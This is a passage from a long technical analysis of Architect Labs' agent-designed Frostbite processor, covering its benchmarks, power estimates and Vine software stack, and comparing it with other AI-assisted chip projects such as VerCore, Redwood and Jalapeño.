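Eight other programs in the test also contain a lot of regular arithmetic: gemm, chacha20, pca, fft, binomial, emeans, lu solve and fea. If vector instructions made all nine programs three times as efficient on the reference core, the overall average would be

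4.59 / 3^(9/25) ≈ 3.1.

Frostbite would keep a substantial lead. The calculation makes the worst-case assumption that the original test used no vector instructions, but the company may well have used them from the start. Publishing the compiled programs would show whether it did without revealing much about Frostbite's circuits, although it might reveal the reference core's instruction set.

The agents changed the compiler and the hardware together to suit the search programs, while the reference core came with a finished design and, presumably, a standard compiler. Some of the difference on the search set may come from that extra tuning. A C programmer who spent a week on each of the ten programs could probably make some of them much faster too.

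### Small inputs and main memory

The three SPLASH-2 programs use inputs a 64th of the regular size. The standard FFT input has 65,536 points and fills 1 megabyte, so a 64th of it is 1,024 points and 16 kilobytes. Architect Labs considers the regular sizes unsuitable for exploratory work. That is a good reason to use small inputs during the search, when the agents have to test many ideas quickly, but a weaker one for the final evaluation, which the company has to run only once for each program.

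Small inputs can favour Frostbite in two ways. First, its design depends on keeping data in small memories next to the tiles, and 16 kilobytes are much easier to keep there than a megabyte. Second, a conventional core has caches for larger data, which take up area and leak current without helping in a test with small data. If, for example, a second-level cache that the test programs hardly use took up 0.4 square millimetres of the reference core's 0.895, the core would measure 0.495 square millimetres without it, and Frostbite's lead in performance per area would be 4.9 times instead of 8.77. It is unclear from Faisal's account whether the published area includes such a cache.

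Larger arrays could be harder for Frostbite to handle even when the data fit. If a program stores its array as a balanced tree, reaching one element takes 10 steps with 1,024 elements and 16 steps with 65,536, an increase of 60%. A conventional core does the same address calculation at either size.

On the other hand, larger problems usually contain more parallel work, so a quad would more easily keep its four tiles busy. A program such as FFT probably has enough work for four tiles even at the small size, but it might not have enough for a full grid of 16.

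Short runs can also miss problems that appear late. In one experiment in *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, a modified core ran normally at first, then entered a slower state at iteration 238 of a benchmark and stayed there. The fault involved the predictor, the circuit that guesses which way a program will branch. A 200-iteration test would have missed it. Frostbite's memories and work-stealing circuits could have similar faults. For example, a memory could slowly fill with nodes the tiles fail to remove. A program that ends within a millisecond might not run long enough to expose such faults.

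Small inputs can also hide the energy used by main memory. A program that fits on the chip needs main memory only at the beginning and end, but a large program may use it constantly, and each access takes far more energy than an access to a small on-chip memory. Suppose the reference core uses 100 units of energy on a program and Frostbite uses 22. If both also need 20 units for main memory, the totals are 120 and 42, and the ratio falls from about 4.5 to about 2.9. Leaving main memory out is acceptable in a comparison of cores as long as the reader knows about it, but a whole computer uses energy for both.

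### How accurate are the power estimates?

The estimates of Frostbite's power could be wrong even though conditions are the same for both designs. The table shows what would happen if a finished quad drew more power than the models predict and the reference core's figure were correct.

| Extra power in the real chip | All programs | Held-out set | fib |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.59 | 3.83 | 1.15 |
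| 10% | 4.17 | 3.48 | 1.05 |
| 25% | 3.67 | 3.06 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 3.06 | 2.55 | 0.77 |
| 100% | 2.30 | 1.92 | 0.58 |

Frostbite would have to draw almost four times its predicted power to lose its average lead on the held-out set. Its leads on individual programs are more sensitive to error in the prediction, and a 15% error would erase the lead on fib.

ITBear reports that the agents reduced the error in Arcmodel's power estimates from as much as 250% to below 5%. No Frostbite chip existed to measure, so the agents must have compared this fast model with a more detailed calculation, probably one based on the circuits. The 5% figure therefore describes how closely the two calculations agree. If the detailed calculation leaves something out, Arcmodel can match it closely and still be wrong about the chip's power use.

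A power calculation based on a finished layout is usually much more accurate than one based on an early sketch, because it uses the real gates and wires, but some uncertainty remains. Leakage varies from chip to chip and rises with temperature. Engineers often calculate power for a short stretch of a program, which may use less power than the rest. The calculation may also leave out circuits outside the quad that generate the clock, convert the supply voltage or communicate with main memory.

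Architect Labs evaluated its earlier chip, Redwood, in a similar way. According to Research & Development World, the company ran the design on an FPGA at 250 MHz and used the measurements to calibrate an estimate for a Samsung 8-nanometre process. It projected 1.75 times the throughput of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for AI programs, with about 47% less power. That would be about 3.3 times the performance per watt (1.75 / 0.53).

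The FPGA is good evidence for the number of cycles Redwood needs, because the same logic takes the same number of cycles on an FPGA as on a chip with fixed gates if memory responds equally quickly. It is much weaker evidence for power, because an FPGA's reconfigurable parts use far more energy than fixed gates and the measurement has to be converted to another technology. Redwood was compared with a real computer whose power was measured, so any error in the conversion changes the ratio, with no matching error to cancel it. If a real Redwood chip drew 25% more power than projected, its advantage would be 2.6 instead of 3.3.

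Architect Labs accepts that matching Frostbite's estimates to real silicon would take several tape-outs, so the first chip may not settle whether the estimates are accurate. If that chip misses its predictions, engineers will have to find out whether the architecture, the layout or the power model is at fault.

### A decisive test

The company's plans would fill some of the gaps. Faisal reports that it intends to do further tape-outs to see whether the simulated gains hold up. Before that, according to TechSpot, it plans a playground where anyone can try programs on Frostbite running on FPGAs. Outsiders could then choose programs the company never considered, increase the input sizes and count the cycles. They would learn little about power and would still need another core for comparison.

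Architect Labs could make a better comparison before Frostbite is manufactured by using open-source cores, which avoid the legal problem because anyone can put their circuits through the same design tools and publish the results. It could lay out the dual-issue, in-order version of CVA6 and the out-of-order XuanTie C910 on the same 7-nanometre process as Frostbite, and release the clock speed, voltage, cache sizes and area of each. The in-order core would show whether the original result was typical of its class, and the out-of-order core would show how much Frostbite gains by leaving out the hardware that searches for parallel work. The comparison should also include a commercial laptop core once there is a Frostbite chip to measure.

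The programs, including the three from SPLASH-2, should run at full size and for long enough to fill the caches and reach a steady temperature. Someone outside the company should pick a new held-out set after the design is final. Processor companies most often use SPEC CPU for this purpose, a suite of large, real applications. *SPEC CPU2026* (2026) examines how representative the suite's latest edition is and how it compares with other suites. Frostbite can't run those applications as they stand, so someone would have to translate a smaller selection into Vine, keeping the algorithm and input the same for both cores.

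Each side should then have experts who want it to win. One team would optimise the C or C++ code, using vector instructions and several threads where they help, and the other the Vine code. Both would have the same amount of time and would publish their source code and compiler settings. Results for the untuned programs would also be useful, because Architect Labs promises parallelism without special effort from the programmer. A chip that wins only against untuned code could still be valuable to a customer who has no time to tune it, but that is a different advantage from greater processor efficiency.

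The test needs manufactured chips with meters on their power supplies. The engineers should run every chip at several voltages and clock speeds and record the time and energy for each program, with and without main memory. They could then compare the designs at equal speed. Suppose a conventional core finishes a program in 10 milliseconds with 5 millijoules. Frostbite might finish it in 2 milliseconds with 2 millijoules at full speed, and might need only 1 millijoule when slowed down to 10 milliseconds. The energy ratio is 2.5 at full speed and 5 at equal speed, so a single headline number would not show that the customer can choose between higher speed and lower energy use. A test chip needs only one quad, and Architect Labs could share the manufacturing run with other customers to reduce the cost.

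## What it takes to run software on Frostbite

Frostbite runs only programs written in Vine. TechSpot reports that existing x86 and Arm software won't run on the chip.

A compiled program is a string of bytes whose meaning depends on the instruction set. On an x86 processor, the bytes 01 D8 add the number in register EBX to the one in EAX. Frostbite has a different instruction set, so the same bytes would mean something else or nothing. Arm processors can't run x86 programs directly either, but Apple's Rosetta 2 software translates them to run on Macs with Arm processors. This works well because both kinds of processor have registers, a program counter and one large memory in which every location has an address.

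A Frostbite tile rewrites pairs of nodes, so a net would have to imitate the registers and memory. If the net stored a million memory locations in a balanced tree, every load would descend 20 levels. The imitated instructions would also run mostly one after another, leaving the other tiles mostly idle.

Recompiling a program from its C source code doesn't fully solve the problem. A C program can store the same address in ten places and write through any of them. Unless the compiler can prove that two writes don't affect each other, it has to keep them in order, so they can't run in parallel.

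### A short program in Vine

This program, adapted from examples in Vine's *References* and Vine's *IO*, two pages of the language's documentation, counts two visitors and prints the total:

```
fn add_visitor(&count: &N32) {
  count += 1;
}

pub fn main(&io: &IO) {
  let visitors = 0;
  add_visitor(&visitors);
  add_visitor(&visitors);
  io.println("Visitors: {visitors}");
}
```

(N32 is the type of 32-bit whole numbers.) In Vine, `&visitors` stands for a value together with somewhere to put its replacement, whereas in C it would be the memory address of a variable. Vine's *Values, Spaces, and Places* calls the second part a "space" and the combination a "place". In a net, we can picture a place as two wires, one carrying the old value in and the other carrying the new value out. The first call receives 0 and sends out 1. The second receives that 1 and sends out 2, which goes to the print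 command. The additions happen in the right order because a wire connects them, so the program needs no lock.

Each type also has a rule for how often a program may use its values. According to Vine's *Fork and Drop*, the programmer sets the rule with a symbol:

| Symbol | Permitted uses of a value |
|---|---|
| none | exactly one |
| `?` | zero or one |
| `+` | one or more |
| `*` | any number |

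For example, a function that fills a list with copies of a value needs the asterisk, because the caller may ask for a list of length 0 or 5. Most built-in types allow any number of uses, and the compiler adds the copying and discarding itself.

This convenience can slow programs down. Suppose a function takes a list as a plain value just to check whether it is empty. If the program uses the list again later, Vine copies the entire list. Adding an ampersand avoids the copy. Both versions give the same answer, so a programmer might notice the missing ampersand only when the program runs slowly.

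### From source code to the chip

The Vine compiler first translates a program into Ivy, a low-level language for describing nets. According to Vine's *Architecture*, the compiler checks the types, breaks complicated expressions into small steps, works out which variables each piece of code uses, and produces a net for each piece. Vine's *Stacked Flow Graphs* describes an intermediate form that allows more parallelism than the one most compilers use. In this form, the program returns from a branch or loop to the code that started it, as it would from a function call. This presumably lets later code start on anything that doesn't depend on the branch.

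The Interaction Virtual Machine (IVM) then runs the Ivy code on an ordinary computer. Vine's *IVM Overview* explains that the IVM turns each net into a list of instructions for building it, such as creating a node or linking two ports. A program starts as a single active pair, which joins its main function to the outside world. Rewriting that pair builds the main function's net and creates more active pairs, which the IVM rewrites in turn until none remain.

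Frostbite needs its own version of the last stage to produce instructions for the tiles. Architect Labs lists the compiler among the layers its agents worked on. That compiler could naturally take over from Ivy, because the program is already a net by then. The IVM's parallel mode uses a central dispatch thread to share out active pairs, while Frostbite's tiles take work from their neighbours. This difference shouldn't change a program's answer, so developers can write and test Vine programs on a laptop before they have access to the chip.

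### A table that several parts of a program update

Suppose a program counts how often each of 1,000 words occurs in a text of a million words, and four workers each read a quarter of it. In C, they can share one table. Whenever a worker finds a word, it runs a single line:

`atomic_fetch_add(&counts[word], 1);`

The processor makes sure no update gets lost. Vine can also update an entry in one line, but its workers can't all hold the table at once. The simplest solution is to pass the table from one worker to the next. If every update has to wait for the one before, a million updates take a million steps, however many tiles there are.

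It's much faster to give each worker its own table and add the four tables at the end. The workers take 250,000 steps. Combining the tables takes 3,000 additions, or 750 steps on four tiles, so the total is about 250,750 steps. This takes four times as much memory for tables, which matters on a chip with small local memories. C programmers often do this too, because cores that keep updating one shared table spend a lot of time passing cache lines back and forth.

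Separate tables work for counting because the order of additions doesn't matter. A booking system is harder because two workers with separate seating plans could both sell seat 12. In C, a worker can use an atomic instruction that marks the seat as sold only if it is still free, so only one customer gets it and sales of other seats aren't affected.

In Vine, one part of the program would own the seating plan and receive requests from the others. That part needs a rule for combining the four streams of requests, such as taking one from each worker in turn. With that rule, if the third worker is slow, the other three have to wait for it, even when their requests are for different seats. Taking whichever request is ready would avoid the wait, but plain interaction nets can't express a choice that depends on timing. The programmer could divide the seats among several owners to reduce the waiting,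 or let requests enter from outside in the order they arrive, but either approach changes the structure of the program.

### What "general-purpose" requires

Frostbite's 25 test programs each perform one computation. A computer also has to deal with devices, run several programs and help people find mistakes.

| Requirement | State |
|---|---|
| Operating system | planned |
| Input and output | Vine can read and print text on ordinary computers |
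| Interrupts | TechSpot's account of the chip mentions no design |
| Libraries | Vine has basic types and operations; compiled C libraries don't carry over |
| Debugging | log messages and a record of the calls that led to an error |

Vine handles input and output through a single value, the IO handle, which a program can neither copy nor discard. Each input or output operation uses the handle and then updates it, so messages appear in the right order while the rest of the program can keep running. A function that doesn't receive the handle cannot affect the outside world. To support the handle, Frostbite would need circuits that connect the tiles to a disk, a network or a keyboard.

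An interrupt is a signal that makes a processor stop its current work and respond to a device. A conventional core must first save its registers. A tile might have less to save, because the net holds the program's state between interactions. The tile could put an active pair for the device at the front of its list, then return to the rest. But the chip would need a circuit that turns the device's signal into a node.

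An operating system has to keep programs from interfering with each other. Interaction nets help because a program can follow only its own wires and can't guess the address of another program's data. But a program could still fill every tile's memory. To stop it, the operating system would have to find all its nodes, which work stealing may have scattered across the chip. The operating system would also need tables of free memory and open files, which many programs would change, so it would face the booking problem throughout.

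Vine's debugging tools are basic. In an example from Vine's *Debug Mode*, a program tries to divide 1 by 0. In debug mode, the programmer sees an error message and the lines that led to it. Without it, the only message is "the net did not return its `IO` handle", which doesn't mention the division. A traditional line-by-line debugger would be hard to build because a net may be working on hundreds of lines at once. But a wrong answer from a pure computation should be the same on every run, so the mistake is much easier to find than one that depends on the timing of threads.

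Architect Labs plans a public FPGA playground, an operating system, and the release of the RTL and the instruction set. Developers could use the playground to find compiler bugs and missing features before there is a chip. A published instruction set would let them write compilers for other languages, so Frostbite would no longer depend on Vine alone.

Frostbite could be useful before it has an operating system. A conventional processor running Linux could send it a net and collect the result, much as computers use graphics cards. Frostbite would then be an accelerator for selected programs rather than a general-purpose CPU, but it would need far less new software.

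### Tendrils Compute, the company behind Vine

Frostbite depends on Vine, a language created by Tendrils Compute, a four-person startup in Cambridge, England, that is designing a competing processor. Tendrils announced $30 million in seed funding on 10 November 2026, eight days before Architect Labs announced Frostbite. Tech.eu's *Tendrils Compute raises $30M to "redo the CPU"* (2026) lists it among several British chip startups that have attracted investors. The planned processor would have thousands of parallel cores, according to *Tendrils Raises $30 Million in Seed Funding Led by Benchmark* (Chaturvedi, 2026).

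Jack Altman, a partner at the US venture capital firm Benchmark, joined the Tendrils board, and the British government's Sovereign AI Fund also invested. Nexithon Technologies calls the $30 million enough for a first chip but not for a product. Tendrils has announced no manufacturing partner, tape-out date, price or customer. Architect Labs is further along with hardware because it has a finished layout. Tendrils controls the development of Vine, but the language is open source, so Architect Labs could maintain its own version if their needs diverged. It would then have to support a language as well as a chip.

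Investors see a growing market for CPUs because AI agents constantly run other software as tools. Nexithon cites a 2025 paper in which running these tools on the CPU accounted for up to 90.6% of the total delay in some agent workloads. But this demand doesn't automatically help Tendrils or Frostbite, because the tools are mostly ordinary programs, such as compilers, web browsers and Python scripts, that run on x86 and Arm.

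### The record of unusual processors

Soon after the Tendrils announcement, commenters on the discussion site Hacker News raised the old objection that parallel processors with unfamiliar designs fail because nobody writes software for them. They listed earlier failures, including the Transputer and the Cell. Nexithon reports that one commenter asked who would want "an exotic architecture on an old process node running a custom programming language". That description also fits Frostbite, which has a 7-nanometre layout and depends on Vine.

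The Transputer, which the British company Inmos introduced in the 1980s, had a lot in common with Frostbite. Each chip combined a processor with a small memory and four links to other chips. Its language, occam, divided programs into processes that shared no variables and sent each other messages. It had some success in embedded systems and research machines. But conventional processors were getting faster every year, and programmers could use them without learning occam. The Transputer's main successor, the T9000, also arrived years late. So a lack of software was only part of the Transputer's problem. Frostbite has one advantage over it, because single-core performance now improves more slowly.

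Sony, IBM and Toshiba developed the Cell processor, which Sony used in the PlayStation 3 in 2006. It had one conventional core and eight simpler ones, each with 256 kilobytes of local memory. Programmers had to divide the work among the simpler cores and copy data in and out of their memories. Studios learned to write software this way because the console had tens of millions of owners, but Sony chose an x86 processor for the PlayStation 4. Vine would spare programmers much of the manual work that the Cell required, but Frostbite has no console to guarantee users for its software.

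Tendrils is trying to avoid the software problem by releasing an open language, Vine, before its chip. Nexithon considers this a better order but not proof that it will work. The Transputer is a warning, since Inmos also introduced its language, occam, before the first Transputers went on sale. Vine is easier to try than occam was because it's free and runs on any ordinary computer. But developers have little practical reason to switch yet, because ordinary processors run interaction nets inefficiently and the promised speed requires the new hardware. The Vine project describes the language as experimental and has only 386 stars on GitHub.

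Sometimes an idea succeeds after its processor has failed. *The computer at the bottom of a canal* (Allan, 2026) describes the Rekursiv, a processor that the Scottish hi-fi company Linn released in 1988. Its hardware checked every memory access for errors and cleared away unused data. The project ended with a machine in the Forth and Clyde Canal, but Allan writes that Arm now sells chips based on some of the same ideas. Interaction nets could succeed in a similar way if established companies added small net-rewriting units to conventional processors, which would still run all the old software.

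Graphics cards offer a more encouraging precedent. Nvidia was already selling them to gamers when it released CUDA, its system for general programming, in 2007, so developers could experiment on hardware that had paid for itself in another market. Frostbite has no such market yet, but it could begin with one valuable program instead of thousands, perhaps one with the irregular parallelism that Cremer of Tendrils recommends. Backers of Tendrils have suggested selling computing time over the internet. Customers would send a problem and receive an answer without installing a new processor or learning Vine.

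AI agents could reduce the work of writing the missing software. Architect Labs' agents already worked on Frostbite's compiler, and an agent porting a C program to Vine could compare the outputs of both versions to find mistakes. The word counter would be fairly easy to port. The booking system would need a new design, and matching outputs on a few test cases wouldn't show that it still sells each seat only once when thousands of customers try to book at the same time.

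## Earlier and parallel work on processors designed by AI

AI had designed processors before Frostbite, but people usually chose the instruction set or the overall architecture first. The table compares Frostbite with six other projects. Enlightenment-1 dates from 2023, and the others became public in 2026. The startup Verkor produced VerCore, a small CPU, and VerTQ, an accelerator for language models. Redwood is Architect Labs' earlier chip. Agentic Architect is a research system that improves individual parts of a processor. Jalapeño is a chip that OpenAI developed with Broadcom to run language models.

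| Project | What people fixed | What AI decided | How the result was checked | Chip made? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlightenment-1 | RISC-V instruction set, examples of correct behaviour | the logic circuit | more examples, then programs on the chip | yes, at 65 nm |
| VerCore | RISC-V, type of pipeline, speed targets | details of the pipeline, multiplier, layout | comparison with an existing RISC-V simulator | no |
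| VerTQ | algorithm, number formats, clock speed, target FPGA | internal architecture, arithmetic units, circuits | comparison with software versions | no |
| Redwood | architectural specification | circuits, firmware, low-level software | tests, formal proofs, runs on an FPGA | no |
| Agentic Architect | the rest of the processor, the score | rules for caching, branch prediction and prefetching | simulation | no |
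| Jalapeño | the chip and the circuits to improve | changes to its arithmetic circuits | tests on the finished chip | yes |
| Frostbite | test programs and goals | model of computation, instruction set, compiler, circuits, layout | software model and simulation | no |

Enlightenment-1 and Jalapeño are the two projects with manufactured chips. AI produced the whole logic circuit of Enlightenment-1, a processor about as fast as one from the early 1990s. Jalapeño was meant for large data centres, but AI improved only small parts of it.

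### Enlightenment-1, a circuit inferred from examples

Researchers at the chip company Cambricon, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Science and Technology of China developed Enlightenment-1. *Researchers Build an AI for Chip Design* reports that they presented it as the first fully functional CPU designed by AI. Their method, which didn't use a language model, started from examples of a processor's inputs and correct outputs. In under five hours, it inferred a circuit that reproduced them.

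The method stores the circuit as a Binary Speculation Diagram, a branching series of tests on single input bits. Wherever the diagram is unfinished, it contains a guess. Suppose a circuit has three input bits, a, b and c, and should output 1 when at least two of them are 1. The first version of the diagram tests only a. When a is 0, three of the four possible inputs should give 0, so the guess is 0. When a is 1, three of the four should give 1, so the guess is 1. This circuit copies a to the output, which is correct for six of the eight possible inputs.

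The program then replaces its guesses with further tests. On each branch of a, it tests b. If b equals a, the output is that shared value, and otherwise it equals c. All eight answers are now right. Both branches can share the test of c, so the diagram needs four tests instead of the seven in a full tree. Each test becomes a small circuit that selects one of two signals.

A processor has too many possible inputs to list, so the program estimates from samples which parts of its design are wrong and refines those first. A rare error can survive if no sample exposes it, so this method gives a weaker guarantee than a formal proof. However, the researchers made the chip and tested it in a small computer that could run Linux.

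The achievement was producing a circuit that worked at all. Its performance was close to that of Intel's 80486SX from 1991, which used roughly 1,000-nanometre technology. Smaller transistors are much faster, so a 65-nanometre chip of equal quality would have been far faster than the 80486SX.

According to the paper's abstract, which Miscione quotes in an online discussion, the design cycle was about a thousand times shorter. At that ratio, five hours corresponds to about seven months of round-the-clock work. The five hours don't include defining the instruction set or manufacturing the chip.

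The researchers also wrote that their method "discovered the von Neumann architecture from scratch", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Researchers Used AI to Design RISC-V CPU in Under 5 Hours*. In this standard design, a control unit directs an arithmetic unit and fetches instructions from the same memory that holds the data. But RISC-V already describes a machine that fetches instructions one after another from memory, and the examples showed how such a machine behaves. The method may have found a sensible way to divide up the circuit, but it could not have found a different kind of computer.

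### VerCore and its 219-word specification

Verkor's agent system, Design Conductor, built the VerCore processor in 12 hours from a 219-word requirements document. The paper *Design Conductor* reports that the system went from that document to a finished layout without human help.

The document was short because the RISC-V manual already defines what every instruction must do. The document also specified much of the microarchitecture. VerCore had to be a single-issue, in-order core with five stages that work on different instructions at the same time. While one stage does the arithmetic for an instruction, another decodes the next and a third fetches the one after that from memory. The core had to average at most 1.5 cycles per instruction and aim for 1.6 GHz. The agent had to get the highest CoreMark score it could within these limits.

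The agent also ran test programs on both its own design and Spike, an established RISC-V simulator. One comparison exposed a typical pipeline bug. When a program jumps to another address, the core has already fetched the instruction after the jump and must throw it away. VerCore executed it instead. Spike's record showed that the third value should go into register 2, but VerCore had written to register 5. The agent traced the wrong value back through the pipeline and found that the circuit for discarding instructions didn't work.

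This check is valuable because people who had no part in the new design wrote the simulator. Frostbite's agents had no independent simulator to check against, because nobody else had used their instruction set.

Design Conductor made some design choices of its own within its narrow brief. It built some versions that lost two cycles at each jump and others that lost only one, and took every version to layout. Losing only one cycle requires extra work in an early pipeline stage, which lengthens a slow path and could force a lower clock speed. If one instruction in six is a jump and nothing else causes a delay, the average falls from 1.33 to 1.17 cycles per instruction, so the one-cycle version is faster unless the other can run at a clock speed at least 14% higher. The agent found that the one-cycle version could keep the same clock speed. Designers of the MIPS processor had reached the same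 solution in the 1980s.

VerCore reached 1.48 GHz and a CoreMark score of 3,261, or about 2.2 per megahertz. The agent-designed RISC-V core tested on an FPGA, described with Frostbite's benchmarks, scored 5.61 per megahertz. VerCore's logic takes up 0.0028 square millimetres without caches, compared with 0.895 for Frostbite's reference core.

TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* notes that VerCore has only been tested in simulation. No factory could make the processor from its layout, which uses ASAP7, an academic kit that models a predicted 7-nanometre process. The clock speed is therefore a prediction too. The title of *Design Conductor* calls the processor "Linux-capable", but the paper doesn't describe it running Linux, and the requirements don't mention the interrupts that Linux normally needs.

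The agent made some mistakes that a human chip designer probably wouldn't. It once reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would mean a shorter path through the circuit. That can be true of a list of instructions, but one line of RTL can describe a long chain of gates, and ten lines can describe gates that work in parallel. Timing reports from the layout tools corrected the error, but this took time and computing power.

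### VerTQ, an accelerator built from a research paper

The models behind Design Conductor may have been trained on openly available RISC-V cores, which would have made VerCore easier to design. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) call this objection "specious" in *Design Conductor 2.0*. Their next project is a better answer to it, because they knew of no existing hardware for the agent to imitate.

A language model stores intermediate results for the text it has processed, to avoid recalculating them for every new word. This store, the KV cache, can take up a lot of memory, and Google's TurboQuant algorithm compresses it. Design Conductor 2.0 started from the TurboQuant paper and a software version of the algorithm, and produced an accelerator called VerTQ in 80 hours. VerTQ shrinks the cache by a factor of 4.3 and can calculate directly with the compressed data. The design has 5,129 floating-point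 units, runs at 125 MHz in the FPGA layout, and would take up an estimated 5.7 square millimetres on a 16-nanometre process.

The new system wrote its own specification, which its predecessor couldn't do well. It also accounted for the layout of the target FPGA, which has four pieces of silicon with slow connections between them. The design fits on three of these pieces and sends few signals between them.

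Much of the work went into checking arithmetic. VerTQ uses short, less precise numbers where it can, so its results differ slightly from those of the software version, and the agent had to find out whether each difference was harmless rounding or a bug. One difference came from a bug in a circuit that calculates exponentials, which used a polynomial that was too inaccurate for some negative inputs. The agent replaced it with a fifth-degree polynomial. For an input of −1, the correct answer is 0.368. The standard third-degree polynomial gives 0.333, and the fifth-degree one gives 0.367.

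The final test used data from all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, but a context of only 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), because Verkor had too few simulation servers. The test could easily have missed a fault that appears only when the cache gets large, as it would with a context of 32,000 tokens.

The AI deserves only part of the credit for a design like this. Verkor's instructions suggested putting VerTQ in front of the memory and fixed the number of bits for part of the compressed data. The human contribution is clearer in another of the system's designs, an encryption circuit. Krishna and colleagues write that Conductor "chose" very different circuits for an FPGA and a 7-nanometre chip, but the user had told Conductor that the FPGA version of a key component would be slow on the chip and that it would need to split this component into many short stages. The main idea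 therefore came from a person, though Conductor worked out how to carry it out and reached 3.2 GHz in the 7-nanometre layout.

### Redwood and the meaning of "deployed"

Architect Labs gave its AI system a more detailed starting point for Redwood. Two architects wrote the specification, and the AI produced everything below it in under two weeks: the circuits, the tests and proofs, the firmware, and the small programs that run a language model's calculations. *Redwood* describes this as "no human intervention below the specification". The two weeks don't include the time the architects spent writing the specification.

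Redwood is a grid of engines for matrix and vector arithmetic, joined by an on-chip network. According to *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026), an article in the Chinese semiconductor publication 半导体行业观察, Redwood can run a language model from start to finish without a separate host processor.

Architect Labs announced that Redwood was "currently deployed on an FPGA platform", meaning that a smaller version was running on a reconfigurable chip from AMD. Redwood itself had not been manufactured, so its speed and power on an 8-nanometre process were projections from the FPGA measurements.

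Running on an FPGA is still a much tougher test of the logic than simulation. At 250 MHz, an FPGA completes 900 billion cycles in an hour, which would take about 28 years in a simulator running at 1,000 cycles per second. According to 半导体行业观察, the company found no bugs when it moved the first version of the circuits from simulation to the FPGA, which is impressive if the programs it ran there were varied enough.

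A change to the specification could reach the FPGA within 48 hours, including new tests, except where the commercial design tools took longer to process the full chip. This may matter more to customers than the original two weeks. A robot maker could try a new language model on Monday, find that the chip lacked a useful operation, and have a revised design running by Wednesday.

Designing chips quickly is valuable because competitors also improve theirs. Buntz (2026) notes in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano* that Nvidia announced a successor to the Orin Nano in the same week as Redwood. Nvidia plans to ship the successor in the first half of 2027 and promises twice the inference performance of the current Super version, which is already faster than the original. Redwood's projected speedup over the Orin Nano is 1.75 times, so the successor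 would probably be faster than Redwood.

Small designs can be made into chips without a large company's budget. The one-person design in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, for example, went to a community shuttle, a manufacturing run that many small projects share.

### Improving circuits and rules that already exist

Agentic Architect and OpenAI took on a narrower task, improving only part of a processor. Agentic Architect evolves three sets of rules. A cache policy determines which data to remove when a cache is full, a branch predictor predicts which path a program will take, and a prefetcher loads data before the program needs it. AI writes variations of these rules, a simulator scores them, and the best become the starting point for more.

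The usual rule for a full cache is to remove the item that has gone unused the longest, but this can be improved. Suppose a cache has space for three items and a program reads A, B, C and D over and over. When D is loaded, the cache removes A, which the program needs next. Loading A then removes B, and so on, so the cache never holds the item the program needs. If the cache removes the most recently used item instead, it holds the needed item two times out of three once it is full. But this rule does badly on programs that return to the same data soon after using it. A better policy might try both rules on small parts of the cache and use the one that works better for the rest.

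Human architects have known all three of these ideas for years. Most of Agentic Architect's improvements likewise combined known techniques in new ways, which suggests that the search relied heavily on what the language model had learned from published research. Such improvements can still be useful, since a processor company cares more about speed than originality.

OpenAI went further towards a commercial product. On the day Architect Labs announced Frostbite, OpenAI published *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, which describes how its models improved circuits in Jalapeño, in AMD's processors and in open RISC-V cores. 凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, gives the main figures:

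| Part | Improvement |
|---|---|
| One of Jalapeño's multipliers | 15% less area, and one clock cycle instead of two |
| One of its adders | 15% less area at the same speed |
| All of its vector unit | about 13% less area |
| All of its matrix unit | about 10% less area |
| Important blocks of AMD's top GPU | up to 14% better power, performance and area |

(The areas are for standard cells, the ready-made gates, so they leave out large memories.)

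The saving on the whole chip is smaller than these percentages. If the matrix unit's gates took up 30% of a chip and the vector unit's 10%, the two improvements would save 0.3 × 10% + 0.1 × 13% = 4.3% of the chip's area. That is still worthwhile because OpenAI plans to install gigawatts of these chips.

This is the best evidence so far that AI can improve on expert chip designers' work. OpenAI confirmed the Jalapeño changes on real silicon, and AMD had already optimised its blocks thoroughly. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI estimates that the AMD work made about a year's normal progress in less than five months. AMD has put some of the changes into a chip it recently sent for manufacture, presumably after checking them carefully.

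OpenAI's results also help fill a gap in the research. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a survey published the same month, finds that researchers have barely tested AI design methods on the calculating circuits and memory systems of AI chips. It names VerTQ as the most direct example of such work, along with a simplification that Google's AlphaEvolve made to an arithmetic circuit in one of the company's AI processors.

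OpenAI (2026) reports that Jalapeño went from design to production in nine months and credits its models with speeding up the work. But experienced engineers, a good partner or a simpler design can also save time, so the nine months don't show how much the AI contributed.

### Will automated search overtake human architects?

The computer architect Karthikeyan Sankaralingam argued in 2026 that AI will design processors. One argument for this view is that the possible designs are practically endless, and a human team can develop only a few of them in detail. An automated system doesn't need better judgement than the team if it can test enough ideas.

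Suppose human architects test 50 ideas, each with a 2% chance of being a breakthrough. They have a 64% chance of finding at least one. An AI system that tests 5,000 ideas, each with only a 0.1% chance, has a 99% chance of finding at least one.

The weak point is recognising a breakthrough. If the test wrongly approves 1% of the bad ideas, the human team can expect one real breakthrough and about half a false one, while the AI system can expect five real ones and 50 false ones. Somebody then has to examine all 55 with a slower, more accurate method. If each takes an expert a week, that is about a year of work.

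Krishna and colleagues at Verkor name human review as the major bottleneck for large designs. The only remedy they have found is for people to think through the speed, power and area limits before the agent starts. Skipping the review is dangerous because, as *Architectural Claims and Design Loops* warns, a project fails quickly and badly when AI runs the design loop and the checks fail, whereas with people it might go wrong gradually.

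Another limit is the agents' ability to set suitable goals. Without the requirement of at most 1.5 cycles per instruction, Design Conductor sometimes produced a much slower VerCore, even though it was told to maximise the CoreMark score, which every wasted cycle lowers. The agent did better with a number that it could measure along the way, but a person had to know which number to ask for. Its successor sometimes set its own targets too high, such as an unrealistic clock speed.

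In Agentic Architect, the quality of the starting design also limited how good the final design could become. Searches that improve a design step by step often have this problem because they tend to miss improvements that require several changes at once, such as a move to interaction nets. More attempts don't necessarily help. The survey of AI infrastructure describes a controlled study in which agents working in an unstructured loop could do worse than a single, carefully worded request.

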